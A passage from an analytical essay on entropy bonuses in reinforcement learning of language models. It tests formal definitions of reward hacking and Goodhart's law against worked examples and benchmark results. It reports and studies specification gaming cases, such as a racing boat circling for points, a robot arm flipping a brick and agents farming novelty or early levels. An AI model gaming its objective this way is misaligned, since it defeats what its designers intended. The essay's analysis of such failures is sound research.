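Adjusting a single weight during training thus gained 7.5 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the best fixed weight. The full method also raised average pass@32 to 76.0%, from 66.0% with plain GRPO, which was slightly below the untrained model's 66.6%. So on these problems, an entropy bonus improved both the reward and pass@32, a separate sign of exploration, as the misweighting account predicts.

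The difficulty rule is harder to classify because it does more than choose α. It changes the relative value of entropy on different questions, and it depends on what the learner has already managed to do, as a measure of exploration should. When the researchers varied the cutoff, average accuracy was highest (55.8%) when only questions the model never got right received a bonus, and lowest (53.5%) when every question it sometimes got wrong received one. Entropy was apparently most useful where the model had found no correct answer to reinforce.

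*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a much less favourable result for adaptive weights. It tested a similar rule from the Skywork developers, which turns the bonus off whenever entropy is above a threshold. With the threshold at the model's starting entropy, 0.366, average accuracy in mathematics was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and pass@64 was 73.8%, compared with 71.3%. With a threshold of 0.2, average accuracy was only 43.1%. Both versions had a lower average than GRPO across the programming and instruction tests, mainly because they did much worse at programming.

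The right entropy target also seems to depend on the setup. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues got their best results at 40% of the starting entropy, whereas here the full starting level worked better than 55% of it.

### The pull of rare tokens

Hu and colleagues think a better weight would not fix the underlying problem. They call the sensitivity of the bonus "structural rather than a matter of tuning" and attribute it to the huge number of tokens that a language model almost never uses.

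Their argument starts from the rate at which entropy changes with a token's probability, which is −(1 + ln p(a)) and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0001 or more. In a vocabulary of 152,064, at least 142,064 tokens are less likely than that. Each of them has a rate above 8.2, so their rates add up to at least about 1.17 million. The same thing happens at every token of a long answer.

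That total overstates the force on the model, and Hu and colleagues caution that it describes probabilities rather than the actual changes to the network. A network produces a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The entropy term pushes a token's score by

p(a) · [−ln p(a) − H],

which is tiny for a rare token because of the factor p(a).

If one token has a probability of 0.999 and 150,000 rare tokens share the rest, the combined upward push on the rare tokens is only about 0.019. If their combined probability grows to 0.1, the push becomes about 1.27, nearly 70 times as strong. The push therefore starts out weak and strengthens as the policy becomes noisier. This may help explain why a policy can look stable for a while and then degrade quickly, as in the run at α = 0.05 that ended in a uniform distribution.

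An experiment by Hu and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, in three ways, changing only the entropy bonus. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.9% with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus on the whole vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus on the likelier tokens only.

Rare tokens therefore caused the harm at that weight. A smaller weight on the whole vocabulary might also have avoided it, but this comparison didn't test that. Surprisingly, the restricted bonus scored only 0.2 points higher than no bonus, so even randomness among plausible tokens seems to have produced little valuable exploration on this model.

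### Paying for differences between answers

Hu and colleagues propose an alternative, Info-GRPO, which rewards variety between whole answers and penalizes randomness within each one. For half of the answers to each problem, they add a short instruction with a random number from 1 to 10, called a seed. They intend different seeds to lead to different lines of reasoning, each of which the model follows confidently.

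The idea comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. For an answer and a seed, it equals the entropy of the answers overall minus their entropy once the seed is known. If odd seeds always led to one solution and even seeds to another, the mutual information would be ln 2, or 0.69. If the model wrote noise regardless of the seed, both entropies would be high but equal, so the mutual information would be zero.

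The objective they use in practice adds

0.005 · [0.5 · H(answers without a seed) − H(answers with a seed)]

to the ordinary reward term. Part of this is still an entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.0025, on the answers without a seed. A model could in principle increase it by writing noise only when there was no seed. That would be difficult to learn, because the two kinds of prompt are almost the same and noise on the seeded ones costs twice as much.

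Replacing the 0.5 with 1 to cancel out noise on both kinds of prompt made training unstable and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 62.1% to 52.5%. With 0.5, accuracy was 4.2 points higher than with plain GRPO.

The method also tolerated larger changes in its overall weight. Accuracy was the same at 0.002 and 0.005. At 0.5, a hundred times the recommended value, it was 57.1%, only slightly below plain GRPO. This is some of the best evidence that the measure matters, because the misweighting account doesn't explain why one term should tolerate much larger changes in weight than another. But the comparison with the run at α = 0.05 is only rough, because the two terms are on different scales.

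Info-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.9 points on three models. On the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was only 0.2 points. Training that model with Info-GRPO produced the most diverse answers of any method on AIME 2025, but not the most accurate ones. The researchers suggest that the model couldn't produce enough valid solutions for diversity to help.

They also retrained three of the models with the Skywork method, which adjusts its entropy weight during training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it gained 2.9 points over GRPO, most of what Info-GRPO gained. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it gained 1.0 point, and on Qwen2.5-7B it lost 0.8.

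It isn't clear whether Info-GRPO worked because of the seeds. Adding them without the new objective lowered performance. The new objective also penalizes entropy on half of the answers, and that alone might have helped. Hu and colleagues say that a run with the same seed on every answer would separate the two effects, but they didn't do one. They also didn't repeat training with different random starting conditions.

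### Leaving tokens out of the bonus

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes AEnt, a method that changes both how entropy is measured and how heavily it is weighted. The paper's bound on the bias of an entropy bonus grows with vocabulary size, so AEnt discards the least likely tokens, which a pretrained model has already learned are probably wrong. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and calculates entropy from those.

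The weight adjusts during training to keep this restricted entropy between two limits. The experiments tested two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. The first model averaged 45.0% with GRPO, 45.2% with an ordinary bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. The second averaged 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%, respectively.

These results support changing the measure less strongly than they first appear to. On the first model, the ordinary bonus had a fixed weight of 0.002, while AEnt's weight was between 0.006 and 0.009 for most of training. The methods therefore differed in which tokens they counted, how large the weight was and whether it could change.

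The restriction was also mild, with AEnt discarding 33% of tokens for one model and 25% for the other. If these are shares of the vocabulary, as the definition suggests, discarding a third of 152,064 tokens lowers the maximum entropy per token only from 11.93 to 11.53. The bias bound would fall by about 3%, which is too little to explain much of the improvement.

In a separate test, AEnt scored about as well with a constant weight as with an adjustable one. With the constant weight, however, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the answers became longer and more repetitive. Adjusting AEnt's weight prevented this inflation but didn't improve accuracy.

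### What a better weight can and cannot fix

The table lists average scores from these experiments. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the benchmarks and training data differ between rows. "Baseline" means GRPO without the extra bonus or with only its standard settings.

| Model | Baseline | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.0 | 23.9 | – | 26.1 (suppress sampled answers) |
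| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.6 | 19.6 | – | 23.4 (suppress sampled answers) |
| Qwen3-8B, first study | 34.7 | 35.9 | – | 38.3 (suppress sampled answers) |
| Qwen3-8B, second study | 46.0 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 55.0 (Clip-Cov) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first study | 45.0 | – | 45.4 | 45.0 (Clip-Cov) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, second study | 45.0 | – | 48.0 | 49.1 (Info-GRPO) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.5 | – | 63.5 | 66.0 (Info-GRPO) |
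| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | – | 40.4 | 41.4 (Info-GRPO) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | – | 46.8 (AEnt) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | – | 64.4 (AEnt) |

In all but one row, at least one way of setting the weight beat the baseline. This result and the improvement in pass@32 that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found are good evidence that an entropy bonus can aid exploration without ruining performance. They count against the strongest form of the gaming argument, that entropy never had much to do with exploration, and show that the weight was a real part of the problem.

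A badly chosen weight was probably not the whole problem. Methods that reward something more specific than token entropy, or that change the sampling, usually did better than an entropy bonus with the best available weight. The experiment with rare tokens also shows that the same α can be harmful or harmless depending on which tokens the bonus covers. If entropy measured exploration faithfully, the designer would have no reason to exclude most of it from the bonus.

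The evidence that the other methods do better is weaker than the evidence that large weights do harm. Most of the tests used models with eight billion parameters or fewer and only one training run per method. On a 30-problem benchmark, a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, although the *EEPO* comparison used the best setting found for each competing method.

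Differences between studies can be larger than differences between methods. Compared with GRPO, Clip-Cov raised the average score by 9.0 points in Zhang, Yuan and colleagues' experiments, made no difference in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, and lowered it by 1.9 points in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The studies used different models, training data and settings, so a remedy's result in one is weak evidence of whether it would have worked in another, including for Verma's agent.

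A cleaner test would train the same model with ordinary entropy and with entropy restricted to plausible tokens, using a full range of weights and the same rule for adjusting them. It would repeat each run several times and measure pass@k as well as accuracy. If both measures did equally well at their best weights, the weight would have been the only fault. If the restricted measure still did better, part of the fault would lie in what the bonus rewarded.

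## What formal definitions of Goodhart's law and reward hacking imply

Published definitions of reward hacking and Goodhart's law differ on whether they cover entropy inflation. The earlier single-token example illustrates the difference. One token out of 152,064 earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and α is 0.1, so the policy that maximizes the stated sum picks the rewarded token with probability 0.127.

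Applying a definition requires deciding what the designer really wanted, which could be reward alone or reward plus entropy at some correct weight. Suppose the correct weight is 0.05, at which the best policy picks the good token 99.97% of the time. The table gives the value of four policies under each assumption. The last policy is a rough stand-in for a trained language model. It gives the good token a probability of 0.30 and one plausible wrong token 0.69, and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

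| Policy | Reward alone | Reward + 0.05 × entropy | Stated sum (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best for the stated sum | 0.127 | 0.667 | 1.207 |
| Uniform | 0.000 | 0.597 | 1.193 |
| Trained model | 0.300 | 0.339 | 0.378 |

### Misweighting as a cause of reward hacking

The argument from faithful optimization treats misweighting as an alternative to gaming. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, treated it as a cause. They described reward hacking as the gaming of misspecified reward functions, and they sorted misspecified rewards into three kinds:

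- Misweighting: the training reward covers the same things as the true reward but gives them different relative importance.
- Ontological misspecification: the training reward uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
- Scope misspecification: the training reward measures the right thing in too small an area, such as only on highways.

They tested nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. As they made the networks larger, the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four ontological rewards and the only scope reward. A second misweighted reward did harm with longer training. In the game Riverraid, a plane was supposed to survive and fly smoothly, but the training reward penalized jerky movement too little. The true reward rose and then fell.

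Pan and colleagues also collected policies to test whether software could detect reward hacking. Of those trained on misweighted rewards, they labelled 9 of 12 as problematic on a highway that narrowed to one lane, and 7 of 10 where cars merged from an on-ramp. They labelled each policy by comparing it with the others and left out ambiguous cases, so these fractions aren't failure rates.

Under their scheme, the entropy bonus is misweighted if the designer wants some entropy but less than α = 0.1 produces. It is an ontological misspecification if the designer wants exploration and uses entropy to measure it. Either way the reward is misspecified, and exploiting it counts as reward hacking.

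*AI Finds A Way* (2026) likewise observes that reward hacking often consists of optimizing the objective exactly as specified. It distinguishes flawed rewards, which the designer has to revise, from gaps in the learning environment, such as software bugs, which the designer has to close. Entropy inflation is a case of the first. If "reward hacking" is used this way, the third premise of the faithful-optimization argument, that maximizing the stated objective is not gaming, is false, though the rest of the argument could still be true.

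### Objectives that rank two policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Here J₁ is a policy's expected return under the proxy, and J₂ is its expected return under the true reward. Going from π to π′ raises J₁ and lowers J₂.

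The always-right policy and the best policy for the stated sum are such a pair. Switching from the first to the second raises the sum from 1 to 1.207 but lowers the reward from 1 to 0.127. If the designer also values entropy, with a weight of 0.05, the switch still lowers the true value from 1 to 0.667. The stated sum is therefore hackable under both assumptions about what the designer values.

Wrong weights don't always have this effect. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designer sets a reward of 1 for each. This reward is unhackable, because whenever it favours one set of rooms over another, that set is truly worth at least as much. If the kitchen were worth 3, the reward would be hackable, because it would favour cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth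 2.5, over cleaning the kitchen alone.

Their main theorem says that, for policies that can choose at random, if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them rates all of them the same. Less trivial unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later slightly corrected the finite-set result, which fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on a single line.

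The proofs rely on expected return being linear in visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Entropy is not linear in these counts, so the theorems don't cover R + αH. For example, a policy that always picks token A has zero entropy, as does one that always picks token B, but a policy that picks each half the time has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If entropy were linear, the mixed policy's entropy would be the average of the other two, which is zero.

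The definition still applies, since it needs only one pair of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a test that doesn't depend on linearity. If a small change to a policy raises one objective and lowers the other, the two objectives rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The reasoning requires only smooth functions, and entropy is smooth as long as every action has some probability. For example, if a policy picks the good token half the time and splits the remaining probability evenly among the others, moving one more percentage point onto the good token raises the reward by 0.01 and lowers the stated sum by about 0.002.

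Hackability is a very poor guide to how much harm to expect. With four actions and A3C's weight of 0.01, the best policy for the sum makes a mistake about once in 10⁴³ choices. The pair is still hackable, because a policy that never makes a mistake earns slightly more reward but has a slightly lower sum. The same is true at any positive weight if the designer wants only reward. If all the available policies were deterministic, however, they would have zero entropy, and the sum would rank them exactly as the reward does.

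Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability is a relation between two objectives, so it does not depend on what happens in training. A run that starts from the uniform policy and climbs to 0.127 never passes through the always-right policy, so it never makes the harmful change that proves the two objectives hackable.

### Results worse than a reference policy

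Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive, because almost no practical proxy could meet it. Their own definition compares the result with a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. It has two conditions:

- The proxy and the true reward are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Otherwise the proxy was never a reasonable one.
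- The policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that five tasks known for reward hacking met both conditions. One was a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles. When cars drive as people do, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely, and the median true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

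With a uniform base policy, the single-token example isn't reward hacking, because training raises the probability of picking the good token from one in 152,064 to 0.127, or about one in eight. With the trained model as the base, the second condition holds, because 0.127 is below 0.30.

The first condition is harder to check because the definition assumes a reward that depends only on the state and the action, whereas entropy depends on the whole policy. One solution is to add −α ln p(a) to each token's reward, where p(a) is the token's probability under the base policy, since this term averages to αH. The total is then 1.12 for the good token, 0.04 for the plausible wrong token and 1.65 for each rare token. The rare tokens have the highest total, but the trained model picks them only 1% of the time, so the correlation between proxy and reward is still 0.95. The example therefore counts as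 reward hacking.

The conclusion would change if the base policy were still right 30% of the time but picked all the wrong tokens equally often. Each wrong token would then earn 1.23, more than the good token's 1.12, so the correlation would be −1 and the sum wouldn't be a reasonable proxy. No base policy with evenly spread mistakes can meet both conditions, because the correlation is positive only if the base picks the good token less than 12.7% of the time, and then the policy that maximizes the sum is an improvement. Hu and colleagues found that real language models concentrate their probability on a few tokens, so the trained model in the table is the more realistic case.

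If the designer's true weight on entropy is 0.05, the trained model is worth 0.339 and the noisy policy 0.667. The designer should then prefer the noisy policy, and the example is not reward hacking. The two are worth the same at a weight of about 0.017. Below that, the noisy policy is worse than the trained model, and the example is reward hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. A proxy may rank some policies wrongly and still pass, as long as its optimal policy does at least as well as the reference policy. The bonus with four actions and a weight of 0.01 passes easily.

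Laidlaw and colleagues prevent hacking by penalizing departures from the base policy. An entropy bonus is a penalty of the same general kind, with the uniform policy as the base. The base policy incurs no penalty, so a policy that maximizes true reward minus the penalty gets at least as much true reward as the base. This guarantee is useful if the base is a competent language model, but with a uniform base it guarantees only a one in 152,064 chance of being right.

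Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the approach to wrong weights. They train a policy against the worst reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy. In one version, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and only the weights are unknown, so they too treat a wrong weight as something that can lead to reward hacking. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all the environments they tested.

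A policy can be worse than its reference and still be worth using. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares performance with a baseline, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the system. If nobody would otherwise answer and mistakes do no harm, the baseline is zero, and a policy that is right 12.7% of the time is beneficial. The same policy does harm if it replaces a person who would be right 90% of the time.

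To measure the size of the harm, Marklund and colleagues add an "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. Choosing tokens uniformly at random is a natural candidate in this example. If the baseline is 0.90, the noisy policy would lie about 86% of the way from the baseline down to the orthogonal value.

### Returns that rise and then fall

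Goodhart's law is often taken to mean that pursuing a proxy helps at first and later hurts. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the decline by its drop height, which is the highest true return reached minus the final one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated many small tasks, paired each true reward with a series of proxies and optimized the proxies with increasing pressure. The true return dropped after a peak in 19.3% of the experiments.

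Entropy has the opposite role in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues. They maximize the proxy reward plus αH and increase optimization pressure by lowering α, so the entropy bonus limits optimization and is not part of the proxy. If the proxy is the task reward itself, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability of picking the good token from 0.127 to 0.9997, and the return never falls. By this measure of optimization pressure, the noisy policy results from too little optimization.

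One can instead treat the whole sum as the proxy and follow the policy during training. Assume that training uses the natural policy gradient in very small, exact steps. This method raises the logarithm of each token's probability in proportion to how far its reward and entropy payment exceed the average. For a single choice, the policy then moves through

p(a) ∝ p₀(a)^s · exp[(1 − s) r(a)/α],

where p₀ is the starting policy and s falls from 1 to 0 over the course of training.

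From a uniform start, p₀ is the same for every token, so the differences in probability depend only on the exponential. The chance of picking the good token rises steadily from almost zero to 0.127 and stops there. That is far below 1, but the chance never falls, so the run doesn't fit the definition.

Starting from the trained model, the good token's probability first rises from 0.30 to about 0.80, at the expense of the plausible wrong token. The rare tokens start with a tiny combined share, but it keeps growing until they hold most of the probability, and the good token's probability falls to 0.127. The stated sum increases throughout. The drop height is about 0.67, which is a clear case of Goodhart's law. The same happens if the designer values entropy at 0.05, with the true value rising from 0.34 to about 0.92 and then falling to 0.67.

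Karwowski and colleagues' explanation of the drop doesn't apply to training with an entropy bonus. They describe training as a path through the set of possible visit counts. When the path reaches the edge of the set, it has to turn, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal. The bonus keeps every token's probability above zero, so the path never reaches an edge.

They propose stopping training early. Their stopping rule prevented every drop in their experiments but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the task. The proof assumes that returns are linear in visit counts, so the guarantee doesn't extend to entropy. Still, a designer with an independent measure of reward could stop the run from the trained model when it peaked and keep a success rate of 0.80 without changing α.

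A policy's success rate can fall without rising first. If the starting policy is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, its success rate falls from the first step. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, looks for a step at which the proxy improves and task performance gets worse. This sign would catch the case above, but Wahi adds that it isn't exhaustive, because a policy may exploit the proxy from the beginning or raise it without affecting the task. It also wouldn't flag the run from the uniform policy, in which the reward and the sum both improve until the end.

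### Which variant of Goodhart's law could fit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. It distinguishes four variants by how optimization causes the collapse. In entropy inflation, the goal could be a useful variety of answers and the proxy could be entropy.

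In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy value also selects for noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally, an option that scores 4 points above the mean on the proxy is, on average, only 2 points above the mean on the goal. Some of this probably occurs with entropy, as it does with any inexact measure, but it can't explain why useful variety would disappear, because the goal still improves.

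Extremal Goodhart, in which the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds in familiar conditions but breaks down at extreme values, is a better candidate. Among the 19 trained models compared earlier, those with higher entropy tended to solve more problems over many attempts, but that relationship has to reverse before a policy becomes uniform. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that such a breakdown can happen either because someone fits too simple a relationship to a limited range of data or because the relationship itself changes. Both seem possible with entropy, because once a policy spreads its probability over the plausible tokens, most of any further increase in entropy can come only from senseless ones.

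In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without any learning. A model trained without an entropy bonus may have high entropy because there are several promising ways to continue, but a bonus pushes entropy up directly, whether or not there is another good continuation.

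Suppose two models have the same moderate entropy, but only one was trained with an entropy bonus. Under causal Goodhart, the bonus raises entropy without improving what entropy is meant to track, so the model trained with it should solve fewer problems over many attempts than the other. Under extremal Goodhart, the two should do about equally well until entropy becomes very high. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues found that a carefully adjusted bonus raised pass@32, which favours the extremal account for moderate entropy. They didn't compare models with the same entropy, so a causal effect may also be present.

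Adversarial Goodhart doesn't fit the entropy example. It requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the proxy, like the Hanoi residents who already wanted money and bred rats for the bounty. Verma's description of the model as gaming its bonus suggests something similar, but training changes the policy's probabilities directly, and nothing in the example requires the policy to have its own goal.

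If the designer values entropy for itself, raising it directly achieves part of the goal, so it is no longer accurate to say that the optimizer is manipulating the measure. An extremal effect is still possible. In the run from the trained model, the stated sum and the correctly weighted sum rise together for a while, then the stated sum keeps rising while the correctly weighted sum falls.

### Features missing from the objective

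Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different fault, an objective that leaves something out. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only J < L of these features. Their first theorem, which Neth draws on, is that if the world settles into a final state under this optimization, the omitted features fall to their minimum.

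To prove this, suppose an omitted feature is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot can then lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the state wasn't final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If no value can fall below zero, maximizing the proxy sets these two to 7.07 each and the others to zero, for a total of 14.14. An even split gives 5 each, for a total of 20. If the system had started with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which total 16, optimizing the proxy would have lowered the total.

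Their second theorem is stronger. It shows that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem holds under a condition called compactness, which roughly means that among the states that resources allow, no feature can rise or fall without limit while utility stays above a given level.

Neth raises two objections. The first is that the theorem describes what would happen if a feature's minimum value were low enough, but not whether it is that low. In Neth's earlier example, 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20 and true utility is x + y. If both features start at 2 and y cannot fall below 0, maximizing x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. If y can fall to −3, x reaches 4.31 but true utility drops to 1.31. The second objection is that compactness excludes every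 utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though proxies can fail under those functions too.

Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. A start at x = 3 and y = 3 satisfies it, because the present utility of 6 is more than the 4.25 available when y is zero, but a start at x = 2 and y = 2 does not. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy misses the best state, but the result may still be better than the starting point.

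The theorem does not apply to R + αH if the designer wants only reward, or reward and entropy, because the sum includes both. Its proof depends on being able to lower a feature without lowering the proxy. When the objective includes every feature the designer wants, lowering one also lowers the objective unless a gain in another makes up for it, which depends on the weights. The theorem becomes relevant only if the designer also wants something else that competes with reward or entropy for resources, and exploration does not necessarily do so.

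An objective can include everything that matters and still lead to very bad behavior. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward, M, for reaching its final goal but must then wait a long time before it can earn that reward again. A proxy adds a reward of M/20 for being at an intermediate goal, which is valuable only as a means. If the agent could reach the final goal once every 100 steps, it would average M/100 per step. Staying at the intermediate goal earns M/20 at every step, so the best policy for the proxy is to stay there. The proxy fails because it rewards a means as if it were an end, not because it omits anything. An entropy bonus also rewards a means as an end if the designer wants entropy only for exploration.

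### The verdicts compared

Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions compare the noisy policy with different baselines. Neth calls the shortfall from the best possible state the "ideal proxy loss" and the shortfall from the starting state the "actual proxy loss". If only reward matters, the ideal loss in the single-token example is 0.873 regardless of where training started. The actual loss is 0.173 if training started from the trained model, but if it started from the uniform policy, there is a gain of 0.127.

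The table applies each definition to the example with 152,064 tokens and α = 0.1. "Trained model" again means the policy that starts with a 30% chance of picking the good token.

| Definition | If the true goal is reward alone | If the true goal is reward + 0.05 × entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: a misspecified reward | Yes: entropy should have no weight, or stands in for exploration | Yes: misweighting |
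| Skalse and colleagues: a hackable pair | Yes | Yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, uniform reference | No: 0.127 is above 0.000 | No: 0.667 is above 0.597 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, trained model as reference | Yes: 0.127 is below 0.300 | No: 0.667 is above 0.339 |
| Karwowski and colleagues, uniform start | No: the return only rises | No: the value only rises |
| Karwowski and colleagues, trained model as start | Yes: 0.30 to 0.80 to 0.127 | Yes: 0.34 to 0.92 to 0.67 |
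| Manheim and Garrabrant: a collapsed relationship | Possibly extremal or causal | Possibly extremal |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: an omitted feature | Does not apply | Does not apply |

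## What the case implies for describing specification gaming

The argument from faithful optimization assumes that maximizing the stated objective is never gaming. This premise is not specific to entropy, so if it is true, it also applies to two of the best-known examples of specification gaming, a boat that drove in circles and a robot arm that turned over a toy brick.

### The boat and the brick

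The boat comes from CoastRunners, a racing game in which players also earn points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers trained a system to maximize the game's score because they assumed a high score would mean a good race. As *AI Finds A Way* recounts, the boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

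*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that its designers wanted to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm turned the red brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

Maximizing the stated objective can't rule out gaming, because specification gaming satisfies the stated objective by definition. If maximizing the objective did rule out gaming, neither of these would count as gaming, and neither would anything else. A policy that scored well without reaching the maximum might still count, but then a little more training would stop it from being gaming, which is absurd.

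A defender of faithful optimization could accept this result and say that "gaming" is always a misleading metaphor in machine learning. That position is consistent, but it removes the contrast the argument was supposed to draw, because if specification gaming never happens, we learn nothing about entropy from the claim that entropy inflation isn't an example of it.

It makes more sense to drop the premise and keep the others. Whether something is gaming then depends on what the designer wanted, so the result can still be gaming when training maximizes a sum with the wrong weight.

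### What the word covers in practice

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues come close to the faithful-optimization argument. They imagine an agent that finds a programming error in its reward function and uses it to collect a very high reward. From the agent's point of view, they write, this is "simply how the environment works", and the strategy is as valid as any other. They still call it reward hacking, which they class as a problem of wrong objectives, where maximizing the objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They therefore treat faithful optimization of a wrong objective as part of the problem.

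Krakovna and colleagues explain that someone developing learning algorithms sees an exploited loophole as a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach its objective, while someone who wants bricks stacked sees a failure. They attribute the failure to the task specification "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and they warn that a better algorithm may find an exploit that a weaker one would miss.

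Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, which helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their match. Both solutions were unexpected, but they differ in whether people wanted the result. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate good unexpected solutions from bad ones.

Later writers also combine the two descriptions. Osei says reinforcement learning agents optimize exactly the reward they receive, and calls the resulting failure specification gaming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole, and says the policy optimizes the reward as implemented rather than the designer's intent. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents trained to maximize their score in NetHack, a dungeon game. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels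 killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's goal. The paper classifies their behaviour as reward hacking, even though it says the agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable.

The premise is therefore false as a claim about how researchers use the word, but it doesn't follow that every unwanted optimum is gaming. In the original list, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), Krakovna calls the category somewhat vague and reserves it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) requires a strategy to be unexpected as well as undesirable.

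Entropy inflation can fall on either side of Krakovna's line. With one good action among four and α = 0.2, the policy that maximizes the sum chooses the good action 98% of the time, which is merely suboptimal. With the Qwen vocabulary and α = 0.1, it chooses a wrong action 87% of the time. That is a complete failure, but not an ingenious one. A designer could have predicted it from the vocabulary size, the reward and the weight.

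Nobody could have predicted the boat's loop from the scoring rule alone, because it also depended on where the targets were and how soon they reappeared. The agent that gained entropy by never finishing its task is more like the boat than like plain noise, since it exploited how episodes end. It is therefore reasonable to distinguish plain noise from the boat's behavior, although a designer who reuses an old entropy weight with a much larger vocabulary may be just as surprised by the result.

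How easily a failure can be fixed doesn't determine whether it is specification gaming. Changing one number can cure entropy inflation, but *AI Finds A Way* describes a case of specification gaming that was fixed the same way and also involved an exploration bonus. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked unlike any stored earlier image. The agent soon left the starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, where animated flowers, water and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went on to explore the map.

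The paper counts this as reward hacking, even though changing one number fixed it. That number determined what counted as novelty, whereas α sets the weight on entropy. A designer can repair a faulty measure as easily as a faulty weight, so a simple repair does not show that the objective was misweighted.

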